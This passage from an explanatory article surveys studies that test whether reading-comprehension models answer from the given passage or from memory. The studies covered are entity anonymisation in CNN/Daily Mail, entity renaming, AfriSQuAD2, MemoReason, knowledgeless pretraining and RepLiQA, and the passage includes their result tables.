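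*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) reproduces a story that begins "if you feel a ripple in the force today" and reports that the official @entity6 is getting its first gay character. A reader who has seen the films will recognize @entity6 as Star Wars, so replacing names with codes doesn't hide everything a reader might know. But that reader couldn't work out from the films which code belongs to a character in a new novel.

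To find out how much reading the test still required, Chen and colleagues built a simple classifier that scores each code in the story on features such as how often it occurs, how early it first appears, and whether the words next to it match those next to the blank. Stories contain 26 codes on average, and the classifier chose the right one for 67.9% of CNN questions, compared with 63.8% for the best neural reader in DeepMind's paper. Removing the most useful feature, the match between neighboring words, lowered accuracy on the development questions from 67.1% to 60.5%.

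A fairly simple neural network raised the test score to 73.6%. Chen and colleagues thought this was close to the limit, because preparing the data had caused problems in most of the remaining questions. Either the program had assigned the codes wrongly, or the codes made the story too hard to understand, sometimes even for people. They concluded that the systems were mostly finding a relation within one sentence rather than following a whole story.

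The codes therefore made it hard for models to answer from memory, but models could still answer by matching words. The codes may even have made matching easier, because they marked every possible answer as a name.

### New names in old passages

A less drastic method is to replace names with other names. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) did this for questions whose answer is a person, an organization or a place. They changed the answer's name throughout the passage, the question and the reference answer. Some of the new names were answers to other questions in the same test. Others came from databases, including U.S. government lists of first names and surnames. A third set consisted of random strings such as "Uqlcs".

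Here are the exact-match scores for BERT, trained separately on each dataset:

| Names in the test | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| From the same test | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| From databases | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random strings | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

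When the names in the passages were replaced with others from databases, BERT lost only 2.4 points on SQuAD but 23.0 on TriviaQA. BERT couldn't give the remembered answer, because it was no longer in the passage. On TriviaQA, the share of its errors that had no words in common with the right answer rose from 69.0% with the original names to 86.8% with random strings.

The difference between the datasets probably comes from how their builders found the passages. For SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, people marked the answer in a text that supports it. For TriviaQA and SearchQA, a program looked for web text containing the answer, and that text might mention the right name without giving any reason to choose it. A model trained on such text may learn to pick Jack Higgins whenever a question asks for an author and the passage mentions him. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that models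 relied more on memory when their training passages often lacked the answer.

Replacing place names lowered scores the most. On TriviaQA, BERT's score fell by 36.3 points when places were given names from a database, compared with 19.0 points for people and 16.8 for organizations. TriviaQA's training set has 12,000 place names and 54,000 names of people, and Yan and colleagues suggest that BERT had trained on too few place names to handle new ones. Another possible reason is that the new places were real, so a passage that puts an event in the wrong country may contradict what the model learned in training, which an unfamiliar surname usually doesn't do.

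The renaming tests can also separate two effects. Replacing a name with another ordinary name prevents the model from using what it learned about the original person or place. Using a random string instead also gives the model a word that doesn't look like a name. On TriviaQA, switching to other ordinary names lowered the scores of both RoBERTa and SpanBERT by 10.8 points. Switching from those names to random strings lowered RoBERTa's score by another 32.2 points, but SpanBERT's by only 16.4.

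SpanBERT's advantage probably comes from its pretraining. BERT was trained to fill in hidden tokens chosen separately, so it could often predict part of a name from the rest. SpanBERT had to fill in whole runs of hidden words, partly from the words at either edge, which gave it more training in identifying a phrase from the surrounding sentence. Yan and colleagues continued SpanBERT's pretraining for 8,000 steps, hiding whole names. Its score on TriviaQA with random strings rose from 51.9 to 55.5. Its SQuAD score fell slightly, and not all of the gains elsewhere were statistically significant.

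Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, renamed far more of each passage. They noticed that 90% of the most frequent cities and countries in SQuAD 2.0 were in Europe or the Americas, so they replaced names throughout its development set with African ones from the database Wikidata. They call the result AfriSQuAD2. The exact-match score of BERT-large fell only from 80.8 to 79.3, while that of DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, fell from 88.1 to 84.1.

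BERT's small overall loss is misleading because its score fell from 79.4 to 71.5 on questions with an answer but rose from 82.3 to 87.1 on unanswerable questions, which make up half of the test. BERT apparently abstained more often when passages contained unfamiliar names, which lowered its score on answerable questions and raised it on the rest.

AfriSQuAD2 doesn't always make memory useless either. In one sentence, the Normans become the Aremu, who give their name to Nairobi, a region in Nigeria. The new sentence doesn't make sense, because "Nairobi" doesn't come from "Aremu" the way "Normandy" comes from "Normans". Nairobi is also the capital of Kenya, so a question about its location would test how a model handles a conflict between the passage and its memory. Siro and Ajayi acknowledge that faulty replacements may explain some of the lower scores.

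### Real and invented versions of the same passage

To avoid these problems, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, replaced numbers and dates as well as names, and had people check the results. They began with 100 texts, mostly Wikipedia introductions and some news stories, on well-known subjects such as the Apollo program and Toyota. Each text has 12 questions. An AI agent using Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and marked everything that needed replacing. Fifteen people then spent about 200 hours correcting the drafts and changed almost half of the question-answer pairs.

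The researchers turned each text into a template and filled it in ten different ways. Every version had to obey rules written for that text. If the original had fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in the same order, and a statesman who lived to 80 couldn't live to 800 in a new version. The researchers searched the web and Wikipedia to make sure the new names didn't already exist. They also made identifying descriptions, such as "the greatest sprinter", less specific.

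One invented text mentions the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the creation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The question is how many years passed between them. The correct answer is 11, but one model answered 9.

A third of the questions have answers that change between versions, a third have answers that stay the same, and a third have no answer in the text. Each third includes 100 extractive questions, and the rest need arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference. The extractive questions with changing answers are the most like SQuAD's. The models were instructed to use only the document. A language model graded the answers that didn't match the reference exactly, and its grades had matched a person's on all 200 trial cases.

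| Model | All questions, real texts | All questions, invented texts | Change on extractive questions with changing answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −3.1 (−7.3 to 0.8) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −7.8 (−12.5 to −3.7) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −5.0 (−9.0 to −1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0 (−12.0 to −2.6) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −5.4 (−10.3 to −0.9) |
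| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −4.2 (−7.7 to −1.4) |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −9.3 (−13.6 to −4.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −1.9 (−6.2 to 2.4) |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | −6.0 (−12.0 to 0.1) |

All nine models did worse on the invented texts, and the drop on the extractive questions was statistically significant for six. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall error rate rose 3.4 points, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

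A mistake in a template could also lower the scores, since it would affect only the invented versions, but it can't explain all of the losses. GPT-OSS 120B missed 78 of the 1,000 invented extractive questions, so its 7.8-point drop means it got all 100 real ones right. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, missed only 39 of the same 1,000. Every model should miss a question whose reference answer is wrong, so there can hardly be more than 39 such questions, half the number that GPT-OSS 120B missed.

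### Familiarity without recall

If the models had been answering from memory, their wrong answers should often have matched the real facts, such as the actual date of an event whose date had been changed. Tighidet and colleagues found that this rarely happened. On the extractive questions with changing answers, at most about 1% of each model's wrong answers matched the real fact. On the questions that required reasoning, the rate was between 1.0% and 3.2%.

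This result alone doesn't rule out recall. A question about Velanthor gives a model no cue to remember a real country, so it would seldom answer with a fact about that country. But on the real text, the model might still have used memory to answer correctly when it misread the passage. Losing that help would lower its score on the invented text, and its wrong answers wouldn't show the cause.

The researchers therefore ran a version that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, which made it easy for a model to recall the original date and give that. For each reasoning question, they calculated the share of wrong answers that matched the real fact, counting zero if the model never got the question wrong. The average across all the questions was between 2.0% and 3.2% for the four models tested. The zeros lower these averages, so recall could explain a larger share of the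 mistakes, but the models gave the real fact in at most about 3% of all their answers to these questions.

A model that answers from memory will still be right if the names are real and the answer hasn't changed. Yet on questions whose answers stay the same, the accuracy of Qwen3.5 35B fell from 86.5% to 82.1% when only the numbers and dates in the text changed. OLMo 3 7B Instruct was hardly affected by new numbers and dates, but lost 3.8 points when only the names changed.

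Familiar details seem to help some models work through a text even when the models take the answer from it. For instance, a model may be less likely to confuse two politicians if it already associates them with different countries. *MemoReason* provides better evidence of this than the nanochat models' higher scores on familiar facts, because it compares two versions of the same question.

The researchers counted how often the names in the texts occurred in the training data of OLMo 3 7B Think and found no clear relationship with the model's losses (the correlation was −0.10, with an interval that includes zero). If familiarity helps, the losses should be largest on texts whose names were common in the training data, so this result doesn't fit the explanation well. But an average count of names is a crude measure of what a model knows about a subject, and the result covers only one model.

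Longer reasoning didn't remove the difference either. GPT-OSS 20B did 3.1 points worse on invented texts at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 points worse at its highest.

Replacing only some of the details can be slightly harder for a model than replacing them all. Accuracy generally fell as the researchers replaced more of each text, was lowest at 50% to 80%, and then recovered a little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real texts, 91.9% with 80% of the details replaced, and 92.3% with everything replaced. In a half-replaced text, a real space agency might launch an invented spacecraft in the wrong year, so the model faces both unfamiliar names and claims that contradict its memory. Much less of a fully invented text contradicts what the model remembers.

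However, the recovery was only 0.4 to 0.9 points in six of the seven models tested this way, and almost zero in the seventh. Tighidet and colleagues don't claim it is statistically significant, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Models that never learned the names

Another way to keep a model from answering from memory is to change its training. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on text in which a program had replaced names with codes such as PERSON184. A name kept its code within a document but could get a different one in the next, so the model had little chance to connect facts with a particular person. The program did not replace numbers or dates, and it missed 10% to 13% of the names.

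For each of these models, the researchers trained a standard one with the same design on the same text with its names left in. They then trained both on SQuAD questions, again using codes for the knowledgeless model. These are the accuracy figures on SQuAD:

| Parameters and pretraining text | Standard, no passage | Knowledgeless, no passage | Standard, with passage | Knowledgeless, with passage |
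|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million, 2.5 billion tokens | 11.2% | 0.4% | 15.2% | 16.1% |
| 1.7 billion, 2.5 billion tokens | 33.4% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion, 2.5 billion tokens | 39.7% | 1.9% | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| 1.7 billion, 20 billion tokens | 27.5% | 1.9% | 49.8% | 56.7% |

The knowledgeless models could answer almost nothing without the passage, but did better than the standard models with it. Replacing more of the names strengthened both effects. At 1.7 billion parameters, average closed-book accuracy on SQuAD and another test was 34.1% for the standard model, 20.9% when the researchers replaced half of the names that the program found, and 2.9% when they replaced all of them. The average score on four tests with supporting text rose from 43.1 for the standard model to 44.5 with half replaced and 48.1 with all replaced.

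The closed-book scores need some caution because the researchers also replaced names with codes in the test questions, and a question about where PERSON184 was born can't be answered from memory. But Cohen and colleagues report the same closed-book average of 2.9% for questions with the names left in, so the model probably does lack the facts. The standard model's 33.4% is surprisingly high, about twice what the largest nanochat models scored even on facts in their training data. Training on SQuAD questions and pretraining on mostly Wikipedia text may explain part of the difference.

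The scores with the passage are also not a fair comparison, because the knowledgeless model's test passages contained codes, and a code such as PERSON184 shows that it stands for a person. As in the DeepMind test, part of the reader's work was already done. A question that begins with "who" is easier if every person in the passage is labeled.

The researchers checked how much the codes matter by giving a knowledgeless model ordinary text on five other tests, but not on SQuAD. Its score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 on FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, and changed by less than two points on the other four. The codes helped on at least one test, then, and if they helped as much on SQuAD, a four-point advantage there could disappear.

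Another of their experiments raises the same doubt. They pretrained a model on text in which random names of the same type replaced the real ones. This should also have prevented it from learning facts, but it scored only 38.1 on Natural Questions with retrieved passages, compared with 35.7 for the standard model and 44.9 for the model trained with codes. Either the codes help in some way besides removing knowledge, or the random names made the text too incoherent to learn from.

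These models are tiny by current standards, and Cohen and colleagues say it's unknown whether the effect would persist with trillions of tokens of training text. The result does show that a model can reach a given SQuAD score with almost no stored facts about the people and places in the passages, but a standard model with the same score may still be using the facts it has stored.

### Invented documents

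Researchers can also have people write completely new documents. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a company whose 80 to 90 writers in India made up news stories, company policies, folk tales and other texts of about 1,000 words each. The dataset has 17,954 documents with five questions each. The question writers saw only an automatic summary of each document, and about 20% of their questions have no answer in the full text. Other workers marked the paragraph that supported each answer but wrote the answer in their own words, so the test isn't strictly extractive.

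One document describes an invented ransomware attack on Greenfield University on October 15, 2023. A model trained before the attack was invented could not have learned about it, but models can still guess some of the answers. The question about this document asks which incident on that date showed the role of insiders in cybersecurity breaches at educational institutions. A model that guessed "a ransomware attack" without the document would have two words of the answer, "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University."

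Monteiro and colleagues compared models' scores on RepLiQA's documents with their scores on TriviaQA, whose passages come from Wikipedia. Every model did better on TriviaQA, and the researchers take this as a sign that models rely more on memory than on the documents they are given. That conclusion is too strong because the two sets have different questions, and one set may be harder, as Tighidet and colleagues point out about comparisons of this kind. TriviaQA's answers are also typically short names, while many of RepLiQA's are whole phrases, which are harder to reproduce word for word.

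NeoQA, a 2025 test, uses generated news events. According to Tighidet and colleagues, it tests whether models fall back on memory when the documents don't contain enough information. This makes it closer to the tests with unanswerable questions than to RepLiQA's comparison with TriviaQA.

Invented facts can also end up in training data. Monteiro and colleagues released RepLiQA in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025 to delay the risk that developers would train on it. All five parts are now public, and a newer model may well have learned about the invented attack on Greenfield University. *MemoReason* has an advantage because anyone can fill in its templates with new names and numbers.

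### Are strange names harder to read?

A model might do worse on invented passages for reasons unrelated to memory. The passage about Velanthor, for example, includes a person called Tarvien Molquesp. A tokenizer probably splits that name into more pieces than it would a common name, and the combination is new to the model.

Yan and colleagues found that unusual names can cause this kind of trouble. They trained a program to recognize names in SQuAD's passages. It recognized 84.4% of the original place names, 43.2% of the replacements taken from databases and 27.6% of the random strings. A model that can't tell that a word is a place has lost a surface cue rather than a remembered fact, and will have difficulty matching the word to a question that begins with "where".

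Real names can also lower scores. On TriviaQA questions about people, BERT scored 54.6 with American names and 44.8 with Chinese ones, although the rest of the passage was the same. SpanBERT's scores were much closer, at 69.1 and 65.2. A name's origin gives no information about where the answer is, so the lower scores with Chinese names probably reflect which names were common in the models' training data.

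On SQuAD, BERT lost 2.5 points when names were replaced with ordinary names from the same test, and 4.3 when they were replaced with random strings, so the strangeness of the strings explains less than half of the 4.3-point loss. Strangeness explains most of the loss on TriviaQA, where BERT lost 14.4 points with ordinary names and 48 with random strings.

In *MemoReason*, Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.4 points when only numbers and dates changed, so strange names can't explain that loss. They might explain the loss for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, whose score fell only when the names changed. A simple test would be to give the invented people ordinary names that no famous person has. If OLMo's score recovered, the strange names were the problem. If it stayed low, the model had probably been helped by memorized information about the real people.

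The distinction matters more for measuring memory than for measuring reading. A person who reads that Tarvien Molquesp formed a council in 1949 can say who formed it, even if they have never heard of him and aren't sure how to pronounce his name. A model that gets the question wrong because of the name has a weakness in reading, even if it wasn't answering from memory.
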